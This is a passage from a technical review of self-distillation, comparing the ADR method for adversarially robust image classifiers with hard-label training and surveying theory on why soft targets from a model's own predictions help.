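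The robust network's predictions also changed much less under attack than the normal network's. In the master's thesis version of their work, Wu and colleagues report an average change of 0.11 for the robust network and 5.94 for the normal one after a ten-step attack. They call the measure Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 0.69, so they must have used some other scale. The difference is still large enough to support their decision to give an image and all its attacked copies the same soft target.

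These observations are weaker support for the soft target itself. The robust network in the comparison was trained on hard labels, so its predictions became cautious and consistent without soft ones. The evidence on confidence is also limited to entropy histograms, which don't measure how well confidence matches accuracy. Hard labels are criticized because they don't account for what the attack did to the image, but ADR's target doesn't either, because the teacher receives only the original. ADR's target differs from the hard label in being softer and in reflecting what the original image looks like.

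### ADR against ordinary adversarial training

Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and for 80 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, dividing the learning rate by ten halfway through and again at three quarters. They picked the best checkpoint by its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on a validation set, then tested it with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy in per cent was:

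| Dataset | Target | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Late drop | Clean accuracy at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Hard label | 48.81 | 43.19 | 5.62 | 82.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | ADR | 50.38 | 47.18 | 3.20 | 82.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hard label | 24.95 | 19.66 | 5.29 | 55.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | ADR | 26.87 | 24.23 | 2.64 | 56.10 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Hard label | 18.06 | 15.86 | 2.20 | 45.87 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ADR | 19.46 | 18.83 | 0.63 | 48.19 |

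ADR gains 1.4 to 1.9 points at the best checkpoint and 3.0 to 4.6 at the final one, so most of its benefit is protection against robust overfitting. Early stopping provides much of the same protection and needs only a validation set. On both CIFAR datasets, ordinary adversarial training stopped at its best checkpoint was more robust than ADR trained to the end. The gain at the best checkpoint is therefore the fairer measure of ADR.

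ADR can also replace the hard label in TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's predictions on the original and the attacked image. TRADES overfits less even without ADR, probably because the network's prediction on the original image already acts as a soft target. ADR raised the best robust accuracy of TRADES from 50.10% to 51.02% on CIFAR-10, from 24.71% to 26.42% on CIFAR-100 and from 17.35% to 19.17% on Tiny ImageNet. The late drop grew slightly on CIFAR-100, from 0.93 to 1.27 points, but shrank in the other five of the six comparisons.

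### Reruns, masked gradients and cost

Wu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison five times, using a 100-step PGD attack. Robust accuracy averaged 52.60% with hard labels and 54.91% with ADR, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.13 points, and clean accuracy was practically identical. The gain of 2.31 points is far larger than the variation between runs. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD, the gain was only 1.57 points, so the PGD figures slightly overstate ADR's benefit.

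The clean accuracies in the main table match those of the first of five runs, so the headline numbers probably come from that run. Both methods were most robust in that run, but the gap between them was 2.33 points, almost exactly the average over the five runs.

A defence can also seem strong because it hides the gradients that attacks rely on, while the network stays just as easy to fool by other means. Wu and colleagues note that heavy label smoothing can have this effect, so ADR's soft targets deserve the same suspicion. They checked for it in several ways:

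- As they enlarged the attack budget, robust accuracy fell steadily to zero. If it had levelled off above zero, the attack would have been failing to find changes that must exist.
- Robust accuracy barely changed beyond 16 attack steps, so the attack had enough steps to do its work.
- The loss around individual images was smooth, without the ruggedness typical of masked gradients. It was also flatter than in a network trained on hard labels.

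AutoAttack is a further check for gradient masking, because it includes Square Attack, which does not need gradients. ADR also changes only the training, and the finished classifier is an ordinary network with no extra component for an attacker to work around, so serious masking seems unlikely.

ADR adds little training time. On one graphics card, an epoch of CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 took 81 seconds with hard labels and 83 with ADR, which adds about seven minutes to a run of four and a half hours. With a WRN-34-10, an epoch took 610 seconds instead of 575. Averaged across the three datasets, the increase was 1.8% for the ResNet-18 and 4.5% for the larger network.

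### What averaging adds and what the soft target adds

ADR keeps a running average of the weights, and averaged weights are more robust even when they aren't used in training. Wu and colleagues measured this effect separately with the same decay, γ = 0.995. They also tested adversarial weight perturbation, which shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most before computing each update. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm, and it makes each epoch take about 13% longer.

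Combining ADR with weight averaging requires no extra work, because the teacher already is the average. One simply keeps the teacher instead of the student at the end. The table gives the gains in robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percentage points, for each combination:

| Dataset | Network | Averaging alone | ADR alone | ADR on top of averaging | ADR on top of averaging and weight perturbation |
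|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1.12 | 1.57 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 1.85 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.32 | 1.92 | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 1.77 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 1.24 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Tiny ImageNet | WRN-34-10 | 2.01 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

On the ResNet-18, ADR alone does better than averaging alone, and adding ADR to averaging gains about one point. On the larger network, averaging alone beats ADR alone on all three datasets, and adding ADR to averaging gains at most a quarter of a point. Based on the reruns, the noise in a difference between two single runs is about 0.2 points, so gains of that size could be due to chance.

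With weight perturbation also included, CIFAR-100 is the only dataset where ADR's gain is clearly larger than noise on both networks. Many of its 100 classes are similar, so a teacher's ranking of the incorrect classes is more useful there than on CIFAR-10. However, the number of classes can't fully explain the gains, because they are smaller on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

The gain in robustness often comes with lower clean accuracy. Adding ADR to averaging and weight perturbation lowered the WRN-34-10's clean accuracy from 87.42% to 86.11% on CIFAR-10, from 63.11% to 62.21% on CIFAR-100 and from 53.35% to 51.44% on Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues suggest this happened because they reused the ResNet-18's settings for λ and τ to reduce tuning. That is plausible, but the ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell, from 59.06% to 57.36%, even though they chose the settings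 for that network.

Adding ADR to TRADES can make results worse. On CIFAR-10, TRADES with averaging and weight perturbation reached 51.25%, and adding ADR reduced this to 50.59%. Wu and colleagues explain that TRADES already softens the target, and averaging and weight perturbation already smooth the weights, so ADR has little left to improve when there are few classes. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, ADR still added 1.1 and 1.8 points.

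Comparisons with other soft-label methods also depend on whether ADR is combined with averaging and weight perturbation. In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tables for a ResNet-18, ADR scores 26.87% alone and 28.50% with both additions. A version of Mean Teacher scores 26.03%, and RSLAD, which distils from a robust network trained beforehand, scores 26.70%. ADR alone is only 0.17 points ahead of RSLAD, and its main advantage over RSLAD is that it does not need a finished robust teacher.

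### Fixed settings against annealing

Wu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with many fixed values of λ and τ. The thesis version gives the results as numbers. Robust accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack was as follows, with the uniform column standing for label smoothing:

| λ | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 3 | τ = 4 | τ = 5 | Uniform | τ annealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.9 | 48.9 | 48.9 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 49.5 | 49.4 |
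| 0.3 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| 0.5 | 49.6 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| 0.7 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.9 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 48.8 | 48.6 | 49.2 |
| Annealed | 49.0 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 50.4 |

Hard labels gave 48.8%. The best label smoothing reached 49.8%, about two thirds of ADR's gain, and the best fixed teacher settings reached 49.9%. Annealing both λ and τ reached 50.4%. Together, the teacher's knowledge of the classes and the two schedules therefore add about 0.6 points over well-tuned label smoothing. Each number comes from a single run, so differences between neighbouring cells mean little, but whole rows and columns are more informative.

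The grid separates the effects of the two schedules. ADR raises λ from 0.7 to 0.95, so the fixed values 0.7 and 0.9 are a reasonable comparison. At every temperature, the rising λ did better than the average of those two rows, by a mean of 0.6 points. This is a fairer test of a rising λ than VISTA's, which included no constant between 0.5 and 1. The temperature falls from 2.5 to 2, so the nearest comparison is with the fixed temperatures 2 and 3. Annealing τ beat their average by about 0.3 points and never did worse, but a fixed temperature of 2.25 might have done just as well.

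Raising λ during training helped just as much with label smoothing, where the soft part of the target is uniform and there is no teacher. The rising schedule scored 49.8%, compared with 49.0% and 48.6% for constant weights of 0.7 and 0.9. The benefit may therefore not depend on the teacher improving, which is the usual reason given for raising λ. A simpler explanation may be that hard labels do the most harm in the second half of training, when robust overfitting sets in after the learning rate falls.

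To test whether a poor teacher early in training holds ADR back, Wu and colleagues started ADR from a network that had already finished ordinary adversarial training. Robust accuracy was 50.11%, slightly below the 50.38% of ADR from random weights, while clean accuracy rose from 82.41% to 83.66%. Starting from a normally trained network gave a robust accuracy of 49.45%. A poor early teacher therefore does not seem to reduce ADR's robustness on CIFAR-10, even though the teacher supplies 70% of the target from the start. In VISTA, too, a high early weight did little harm.

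These experiments include no reversed schedules and no tests of whether the same pattern holds on other datasets. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the best λ and τ vary between datasets and that poor choices limit the gains. They leave finding the settings automatically to future work.

### Distilling from the best and the last checkpoint

A schedule that rises until the end gives the teacher the most weight when robust overfitting is worst. Lee and Chung tested how much a teacher's overfitting matters. They trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on hard labels and kept two checkpoints, the one with the highest robust test accuracy and the last one. They then trained new ResNet-18s from scratch, each with one of these frozen checkpoints as its teacher. The best checkpoint reduced robust overfitting in its student, and the last checkpoint made it worse.

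Lee and Chung's experiment suggests that ADR would do better to freeze its teacher at its peak or choose it by validation accuracy. With γ = 0.995, the teacher averages over about half an epoch, so by the end of training it is close to the last checkpoint, not the best one. The weight given to the teacher also rises from 0.83 at epoch 100, around when robust accuracy peaks, to 0.95 at the end.

The warning may not fully apply to ADR, because Lee and Chung's last checkpoint had trained on hard labels to the end, while ADR's teacher averages the weights of a student that never trained on them. ADR also softens its teacher's predictions. The late drop of 3.20 points on CIFAR-10 shows that ADR still overfits, but less than ordinary training does.

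Lee and Chung's explanation depends more on the teacher's confidence than on its age. They analysed a small two-layer network in which some training images can only be classified by a feature that the student cannot represent. Hard labels or a confident teacher push the student to be certain about those images, which it can only do by memorising their random noise. An attacker can then exploit the memorised noise on new images. Lee and Chung proved that the robust error in this setting ends up at one half or more, no better than guessing between the two classes. If the teacher is unsure about those images, the student no longer has to memorise their noise, and the robust error falls towards zero. The proof assumes a fixed teacher and a student designed to be unable to represent the feature, so it describes a mechanism but does not predict the size of the effect in real networks.

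Experiments support this. Lee and Chung distilled robust networks from RobustBench, a public collection and leaderboard of defences, into ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with five distillation methods. They used entropy (at most 2.30 for ten classes) to measure each teacher's uncertainty on the images that a ResNet-18 cannot learn. With a very confident teacher (entropy 0.06), the students' final robust accuracy averaged 40.68%, and their accuracy under a 20-step attack had fallen 7.2 points from its peak. With an unsure teacher (entropy 1.88), the average was 50.59% and the drop was 0.5 points, even though the confident teacher was more robust (66.10% against 57.71%).

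A related study, by Lee and Chung (2026), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, had already linked confident teachers to unstable students. The measure of instability was adversarial variance, which is how much a student's predictions on attacked images would change if it trained on a different sample of data. Four robust teachers gave these results with a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10:

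| Teacher's robust accuracy (%) | Student's robust accuracy (%) | Student's late drop (points) | Adversarial variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.94 | 52.21 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| 63.38 | 41.08 | 7.01 | 0.306 |
| 64.20 | 50.94 | 0.20 | 0.027 |
| 73.71 | 44.07 | 5.44 | 0.083 |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student, and only the two confident teachers produced weak students. When Lee and Chung mixed more and more of the true label into the predictions of one of the good teachers, the adversarial variance rose steadily. ADR uses the same mixture, so this result suggests that lowering the label's share late in training is right as long as the teacher is unsure where the student is weak.

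This gives a different justification for ADR's schedule. A rising λ may work because it keeps the target soft when overfitting begins, while the temperature stops an overfitted teacher from becoming too confident. In an idealised calculation of where ADR's feedback loop settles on CIFAR-10, the final target has an entropy of about 2.27, higher than that of Lee and Chung's unsure teacher. Targets from real networks will not get that close to uniform. On CIFAR-100, τ falls to 1, so the temperature no longer limits the teacher's confidence at the end of training, and a higher final temperature might reduce overfitting further.

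The same reasoning counts against ADR's correction, which moves the target towards the hard label on images where the teacher prefers a wrong class. The student will be unable to learn some of those images, and under Lee and Chung's theory these should have a less certain target. But the images the teacher gets wrong only partly overlap with the ones Lee and Chung call unlearnable, which are those that networks misclassify under attack. ADR's teacher is given the original images, and it classifies many of the unlearnable ones correctly.

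In their study of adversarial variance, Lee and Chung also proposed weighting each image's loss by the teacher's entropy on the attacked version, so that images on which the teacher is overconfident contribute little. With the most robust teacher, the student's robust accuracy rose to 50.34%, compared with 44.94% for the best existing method. With a teacher whose predictions were already uncertain, it rose only from 52.55% to 52.69%. An EMA teacher could use the same weighting, but this would require another forward pass on the attacked image.

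### Robust accuracy in 2026

Wu and colleagues presented ADR at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, and all the ADR figures here come from their own experiments. Lee and Chung do not include ADR among the methods they compare, so any ranking has to combine figures from different papers with somewhat different training recipes. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, these are useful reference points:

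| Network | Training | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Hard labels, best checkpoint | 48.81 | 82.52 |
| ResNet-18 | ADR with averaging and weight perturbation | 51.18 | 83.26 |
| ResNet-18 | Distilled from an unsure WRN-34-20 | 52.69 | 85.78 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 100 million generated images | 58.50 | 87.35 |
| WRN-94-16 | Leading model on RobustBench | 73.71 | 93.68 |

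A good outside teacher gives a network of the same size higher accuracy than ADR does on both adversarial and clean images, but that teacher has to be trained first. Extra data helps much more. A network of similar size trained on generated images scored about seven points above ADR's best result. The two can also be combined. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues added a million generated images to ADR and raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18-sized network from 28.50% to 29.59%, and that of a WRN-34-10 from 31.60% to 32.19%. The leading CIFAR-100 model, a WRN-70-16, reaches 42.66%.

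Sources disagree about which CIFAR-10 model is first. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, ranks a different WRN-94-16 first, at 75.28%, made with a method called MeanSparse. Lee and Chung list that network at 73.10%, behind the one in the table, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks first. The lower figure may come from a stronger attack. Either way, the best models still fail on about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images, and the newest of the 98 models Bunzel counted for this task dates from 2024.

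Robust models are also still less accurate on clean images than ordinary models. Bunzel compared robust and ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found an average gap of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10. An ordinary ResNet-18 classifies 93.02% of the test images correctly, about ten points more than the best ResNet-18 trained with ADR.

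## Why a model can gain from its own predictions

ADR and PS-KD improve a classifier without new data or a larger network. The teacher has the same architecture as the student and learned from the same images and labels, so its predictions contain no information about the task beyond what is in the data. In *Optimal Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, Rinaldo (2026) asks how self-distillation could work if "no new data or model is introduced."

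The gain has to come from how the network uses its data. A network trained once on hard labels may fit noise, memorise wrong labels or become overconfident. Training on a mixture of labels and the network's own predictions can get more out of the same data, though researchers disagree about which of these faults it mainly corrects.

### Stronger regularisation

Regularisation keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Borup and Andersen (2021) studied its role in self-distillation in *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance*, using kernel ridge regression, which fits a curve to numbers by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The strength of the penalty is s here and λ in their paper, where α is the label's weight. After an ordinary first fit, each round trains a new model from scratch on the usual mixed target, with the previous model as the teacher.

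Any set of labels is a sum of patterns across the training examples. A pattern that similar examples share, such as a smooth trend, has a large strength d. A pattern that jumps between neighbouring examples, as noise often does, has a small d. The first fit reproduces a fraction a = d/(d + s) of each pattern, and every later round changes that fraction to

fraction ← a × (λ × fraction + 1 − λ)

With s = 1, a strong pattern (d = 9) and a weak one (d = 1) shrink like this:

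| | Strong, λ = 1 | Weak, λ = 1 | Strong, λ = 0.75 | Weak, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After 1 round | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| After 4 rounds | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

The weak pattern loses proportionally more, which helps as long as weak patterns are mostly noise. At λ = 1 the shrinking ends in the collapse described earlier, but when λ < 1 the labels stop it at a factor of d/(d + s/(1 − λ)). Fitting the original labels once with a penalty of s/(1 − λ) gives the same result, so self-distillation repeated indefinitely at λ = 0.75 is equivalent to quadrupling the penalty.

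Borup and Andersen illustrate this by fitting eleven noisy points from a sine curve. At λ = 1, the fit improved for a few rounds and then flattened towards zero. At λ = 0.75, it had nearly settled on a useful curve after six fits. When they chose the best λ for each round, one round of distillation was effectively enough.

Deep networks show some of the same behaviour. When Zhang and Sabuncu trained ResNet-34s on more CIFAR-10 images, the student's advantage over its teacher shrank. On CIFAR-100, the advantage shrank as they raised weight decay. Any regulariser should help less when data are plentiful or the network is already well regularised.

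Self-distillation acts much like a stronger penalty, but raising the penalty and skipping the teacher would not give quite the same result. A single round at λ = 1 multiplies each pattern by a², and no single penalty does that for all patterns at once. This extra freedom matters only if it still helps once the penalty is well chosen.

### The best constant weight

Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) answer this question for ridge regression, the linear version of the same method, in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*. They write ξ for the trust weight λ. Their central results require almost no assumptions about the data.

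Take the teacher and a "pure" student, which trains only on the teacher's predictions with the same penalty. Because ridge regression is linear in its targets, a student trained on the mixture predicts exactly

(1 − λ) × teacher's prediction + λ × pure student's prediction

Choosing λ therefore means choosing a point on the line through two models. Let R be the teacher's mean squared error on new examples, C the mean product of the teacher's error and the pure student's error, and D the mean squared difference between their predictions. Then

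best λ = (R − C) / D

and the error at that λ is R − (R − C)²/D, which is never above the teacher's. Borup and Andersen had derived an equivalent formula with the errors measured on validation data.

A model with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose the true relation is y = x, so the correct slope is 1, but noise in the labels gives them a slope of 1.2. A penalty that keeps 90% of the slope gives a teacher with slope 1.08 and a pure student with slope 0.972. Their errors are 0.08 and −0.028, so R is 0.0064, C is −0.0022 and D is 0.0117, and the best λ is 0.74. The student's slope is then 1.08 − 0.74 × 0.108, which is 1.00. Other combinations of noise and penalty give very different answers:

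| Slope of the labels | Share kept by the penalty | Teacher | Pure student | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 2.59 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −1.33 |

A single λ cannot correct all of a real model's many weights, so the model's error does not fall to zero as it does here.

The best λ can therefore lie outside the range from 0 to 1. When λ is above 1, the label has a negative weight and the student moves away from the label, which Rinaldo calls "anti-learning". This happens when the labels are very noisy and the penalty is too weak. When λ is below 0, the student moves away from the teacher and past the label, which offsets a penalty that is too strong. On the datasets that Dang and colleagues plotted, the best λ was between 0 and 1 only for a narrow range of penalties.

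The best λ is positive if a stronger penalty would have improved the teacher and negative if a weaker one would have. If the teacher already has the best possible penalty, the best λ is zero and distilling at that penalty gains nothing.

Tuning the penalty and λ together can still produce a student that beats the best teacher. This happened on two of four datasets, blog-post comments and air quality, but not on crime statistics or on CIFAR-10 image features from a pretrained ResNet-18. In ridge regression, self-distillation therefore mostly corrects for a badly chosen penalty. In one idealised case, a teacher with almost no penalty produced a student within 0.01% of the best possible error.

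These results apply to squared error, and Rinaldo lists classification as future work. Weights outside 0 to 1 do not carry over directly to the cross-entropy loss. At λ = 1.5, if the teacher gives the labelled class a probability of 0.2, the target for that class is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The gradient on that class's logit, p − q, is then always positive, so training would lower the logit without limit.

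Borup and Andersen adapted their weight formula to neural networks by training one extra network per round on predictions alone. With ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, the estimated weight did about as well as the best fixed weight from a grid of ten. Over five rounds, estimating the weight takes 11 training runs, compared with 51 for the grid search. In the published version, they add that their weight is best only for a single round and is a greedy guess when there are several.

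### Averaging out wrong labels

Another explanation is that predictions are less noisy than labels, because each prediction combines the labels of many similar images, and independent mistakes in those labels tend to cancel.

Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, made this exact for a softmax classifier on fixed features. They assume that images of the same true class have more similar features than images of different classes, and they replace the softmax with a straight-line approximation. Each new student trains only on its predecessor's predictions. After t trainings, counting the teacher's as the first, the prediction for a training image is

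pᵗ × its own label + (qᵗ − pᵗ) × the average label of its true class + (1 − qᵗ) × uniform

The numbers p and q depend on the penalty and on how similar the images are, with p < q < 1. Because pᵗ shrinks faster than qᵗ, the image's own label fades before the class average does.

One of their illustrations has ten classes with 100 images each, which gives p = 0.495 and q = 0.664. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. The predictions for a cat photograph labelled "truck" are then:

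| Trainings | Cat | Truck | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (teacher) | 0.135 | 0.536 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.174 | 0.310 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 0.174 | 0.200 | 0.078 |
| 4 | 0.161 | 0.147 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 |

The fourth model classifies the photograph correctly, even though the photograph is mislabeled and no model was given its correct label. In general, this requires the share of correct labels in the class to exceed the share of any particular wrong label by more than 1/((q/p)ᵗ − 1). More rounds make this condition easier to meet, but they also bring every prediction closer to uniform.

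The experiments support the averaging more than the repetition. Jeong and Chung trained classifiers on features from a pretrained ResNet-34, using CIFAR-100 with 70% of the labels wrong. One round of distillation raised accuracy from 51.17% to 52.88%, and further rounds added nothing. With 85% of the labels wrong, one round raised accuracy from 35.31% to 38.32%, and two more rounds raised it only to 38.42%.

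A cruder target did better at the highest noise level, reaching 42.20%. It gave a probability of one half to each of the teacher's top two classes and zero to the rest. On a mislabelled image, the teacher's top class is often the wrong label and its second choice the true class. Across similar images, the probability given to the true class adds up, while the probability given to wrong labels is spread over different classes.

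#### Hard guesses against soft ones

Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, tried to separate this denoising from the benefit of soft targets. Their data come from two overlapping normally distributed clusters, one for each class, with some labels flipped at random. A linear classifier trains on the labels, and each later model trains on the previous model's predictions. They computed the error for very large datasets with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that gives precise answers without rigorous proof. This let them tune every setting, so they would not miss a benefit because of poor tuning.

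The gain came mainly from the model's hard (yes-or-no) guesses correcting wrong labels. One round of soft targets reduced the error by less than 0.4 percentage points when the labels were correct. With wrong labels, replacing the soft predictions with hard guesses kept most of the gain.

The gain also depended on the size of the dataset. With 40% of labels flipped and ten or more examples per input dimension, three rounds of distillation brought the error close to that of training on correct labels. With fewer than about 0.2 examples per dimension, the teacher was too inaccurate to correct many labels. The gain was largest in between, where the teacher is good enough to fix labels but still has room to improve. Results on cat and dog photographs from CIFAR-10, with 40% of labels flipped and features from a pretrained ResNet-18, partly matched this pattern. Distillation gained about 5% with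 a moderate number of images and almost nothing with many.

Takanami and colleagues also found that it helps to stop after a few rounds. (Their "early stopping" limits the number of rounds, not the epochs within each round.) The classifier's alignment with the true direction between the clusters peaked in the first rounds, while the noise in its predictions kept growing. With a very strong penalty and too few examples, the error approached 50%, the same as guessing, as the number of rounds grew without limit. Stopping at the peak performed nearly as well as tuning all the settings.

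When one class was more common than the other, a strong penalty also made the model drift towards assigning almost everything to one class, because it shrank the weights but not the constant term that shifts the boundary. Fixing the constant at its value from the first model largely solved this.

Denoising is a convincing explanation for the large gains that self-distillation makes on noisy labels, but a weaker one for gains on clean benchmarks. The finding that soft targets add little is also limited in scope, because it comes from a two-class model. With two classes, a soft target is a single number, so it cannot rank the wrong classes. Frank and Davis found that this ranking helped students of well-trained teachers.

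### Smoothing each example by a different amount

Zhang and Sabuncu attribute the gains on clean labels to the teacher's ability to vary its confidence from image to image. Two teachers can be equally soft on average even if one gives the labelled class a probability of 0.85 on every image and the other gives it 0.99 on a typical cat and much less on a blurred one. Zhang and Sabuncu call this variation confidence diversity, and measure it as the entropy, over the training images, of the probability that the teacher gives to the labelled class.

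Zhang and Sabuncu derive the mixed target from Bayesian statistics. The teacher's prediction acts as a prior, a belief about the image before seeing its label. The label counts as one observation and the prior as β observations, divided among the classes in proportion to the teacher's probabilities. The student's best estimate is then the mixed target with λ = β/(1 + β). On this reading, ADR's teacher counts for about 2.3 observations at λ = 0.7 and 19 at λ = 0.95. The derivation also gives each image its own weight, which they dropped because it hardly varied in practice.

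The prior is not really independent of the label, because the teacher trained on that label. If the teacher has memorised it, combining the prior with the label counts the same observation twice.

Zhang and Sabuncu tested whether diversity matters beyond average softness by comparing self-distillation with label smoothing at the same average softness. They set label smoothing to leave a probability of 0.85 on the labelled class and chose the teacher's temperature so that the mixed targets also averaged about 0.85 on that class. Self-distillation was more accurate in every comparison, across residual and densely connected networks on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and a dataset of 200 bird species. It was also generally better calibrated.

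Beta smoothing produces diverse targets without first training a teacher. It uses an EMA copy of the network to rank the images in each batch by confidence, draws random amounts of smoothing from a Beta distribution, and gives the least smoothing to the most confident images. As in label smoothing, the wrong classes all get the same probability, but the amount of smoothing varies by image. Beta smoothing beat label smoothing in every case except ResNet on CIFAR-100.

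Diverse targets are not enough on their own. When Zhang and Sabuncu assigned the same random amounts of smoothing to images without regard to confidence, most of the benefit disappeared. The teacher's quality also mattered. A ResNet student did better with a DenseNet teacher than with a ResNet one, and a DenseNet student did worse with a ResNet teacher, even though the average softness and diversity of the targets stayed the same. The benefit seems to come from accurately judging which images are ambiguous, and diverse targets are only a sign of this.

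In their experiments, training directly on the EMA copy's predictions, following the Mean Teacher recipe, was less accurate and less well calibrated than Beta smoothing on all three datasets. The copy ranked images well, but its probabilities made worse targets. This test did not include ADR's softening or its rising λ, so it does not show whether ADR's recipe works.

### When the teacher moves

Almost all of these results assume a teacher that has finished training, whereas an EMA teacher changes at every step. Zhang and Sabuncu point out that a constantly changing prior does not fit their Bayesian derivation. None of the analyses discussed here covers a teacher with averaged weights or derives the best way to raise λ during a single training run.

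Borup and Andersen come closest to analysing a changing λ, because their formula allows a different weight in each round. If two runs use different values of λ early on and the same values later, their update rule multiplies the difference between the runs by a × λ in every later round. For a strong pattern with a = 0.9 and a final λ of 0.95, less than 1% of that difference remains after 30 rounds. The early part of the schedule therefore has almost no effect on the final result, which fits the finding that a high early λ did little harm in VISTA and ADR. But this also means that kernel regression cannot explain why a schedule would beat a constant λ set to the schedule's final value. Any such benefit has to come from things the theory leaves out, such as memorisation or stopping before training has converged.

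The result for infinitely many rounds agrees with the earlier calculation that a high λ amounts to stronger weight decay when the teacher stays close to the student. ADR's schedule would raise the multiplier on weight decay from about 3 to 20. This would explain why a rising λ also helped in ADR's ablation when the soft part of the target was uniform. Raising weight decay along the same curve without a teacher would test this explanation.

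**Keeping the label in the target makes denoising harder.** Jeong and Chung's students train on predictions alone, so an image's own label fades with each round. ADR puts the label back into every target. If the mislabelled cat in the table above keeps 5% of its label in every round, the same calculation leaves "truck" ahead of "cat" in all rounds. Self-distillation from scratch also restarts the student each round, which ADR never does. Denoising with an EMA teacher therefore relies more on the network learning the correct labels first.

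*Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (Adelöw, Gamba and Maki, 2025) analyses targets that move during training, though it averages predictions instead of weights. Each image has a tally of evidence for every class, which starts with 1,000 counts on the label in most of the experiments. After every epoch, the method multiplies the tally by 0.99 and adds the network's latest prediction as one more count. The target is the tally divided by its total. With this starting count, the original label makes up 85% of the target after 100 epochs and 61% after 200, so λ rises from 0.15 to 0.39 between those points without a hand-designed schedule.

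This method did better than PS-KD on Tiny ImageNet, where a ResNet-101 reached 67.26% against 65.47%. On CIFAR-100 its lead was at most 0.6 points, and on CIFAR-10 PS-KD was slightly ahead.

The count treats each epoch's prediction as new evidence. Adelöw and colleagues justify this by noting that a single image in a large dataset barely affects the network, so the network's predictions for that image depend little on its label. They also found little linear dependence between successive predictions. Still, a network that mistakes a cat for a dog in one epoch will probably do so again in the next, and the count would treat the repeated mistake as more evidence.

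Adelöw and colleagues also disagree with Borup and Andersen about the label. In kernel regression, keeping the label prevents the signal from shrinking away. Adelöw and colleagues argue that in a deep network, hard labels late in training push all images of a class towards the same internal representation and the wrong classes' probabilities towards zero, which erases the information that the teacher is supposed to pass on. Both can be right, since the signal shrinks when the label's weight is too low for too long, and the teacher's information is erased when that weight stays too high. A λ that rises but stops short of 1 is a reasonable compromise, though neither analysis establishes where it should stop.

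The sign rule for ridge regression is another argument for a rising λ, if the analogy between ridge regression and network training holds. Stopping training early has much the same effect as a strong penalty, so a network resembles an over-regularised model early in training and an under-regularised one late in training. The best λ would then be zero or negative at first and rise once the network starts to overfit. In adversarial training, this would mean raising λ when robust overfitting begins, about halfway through the run, rather than steadily from the first epoch.
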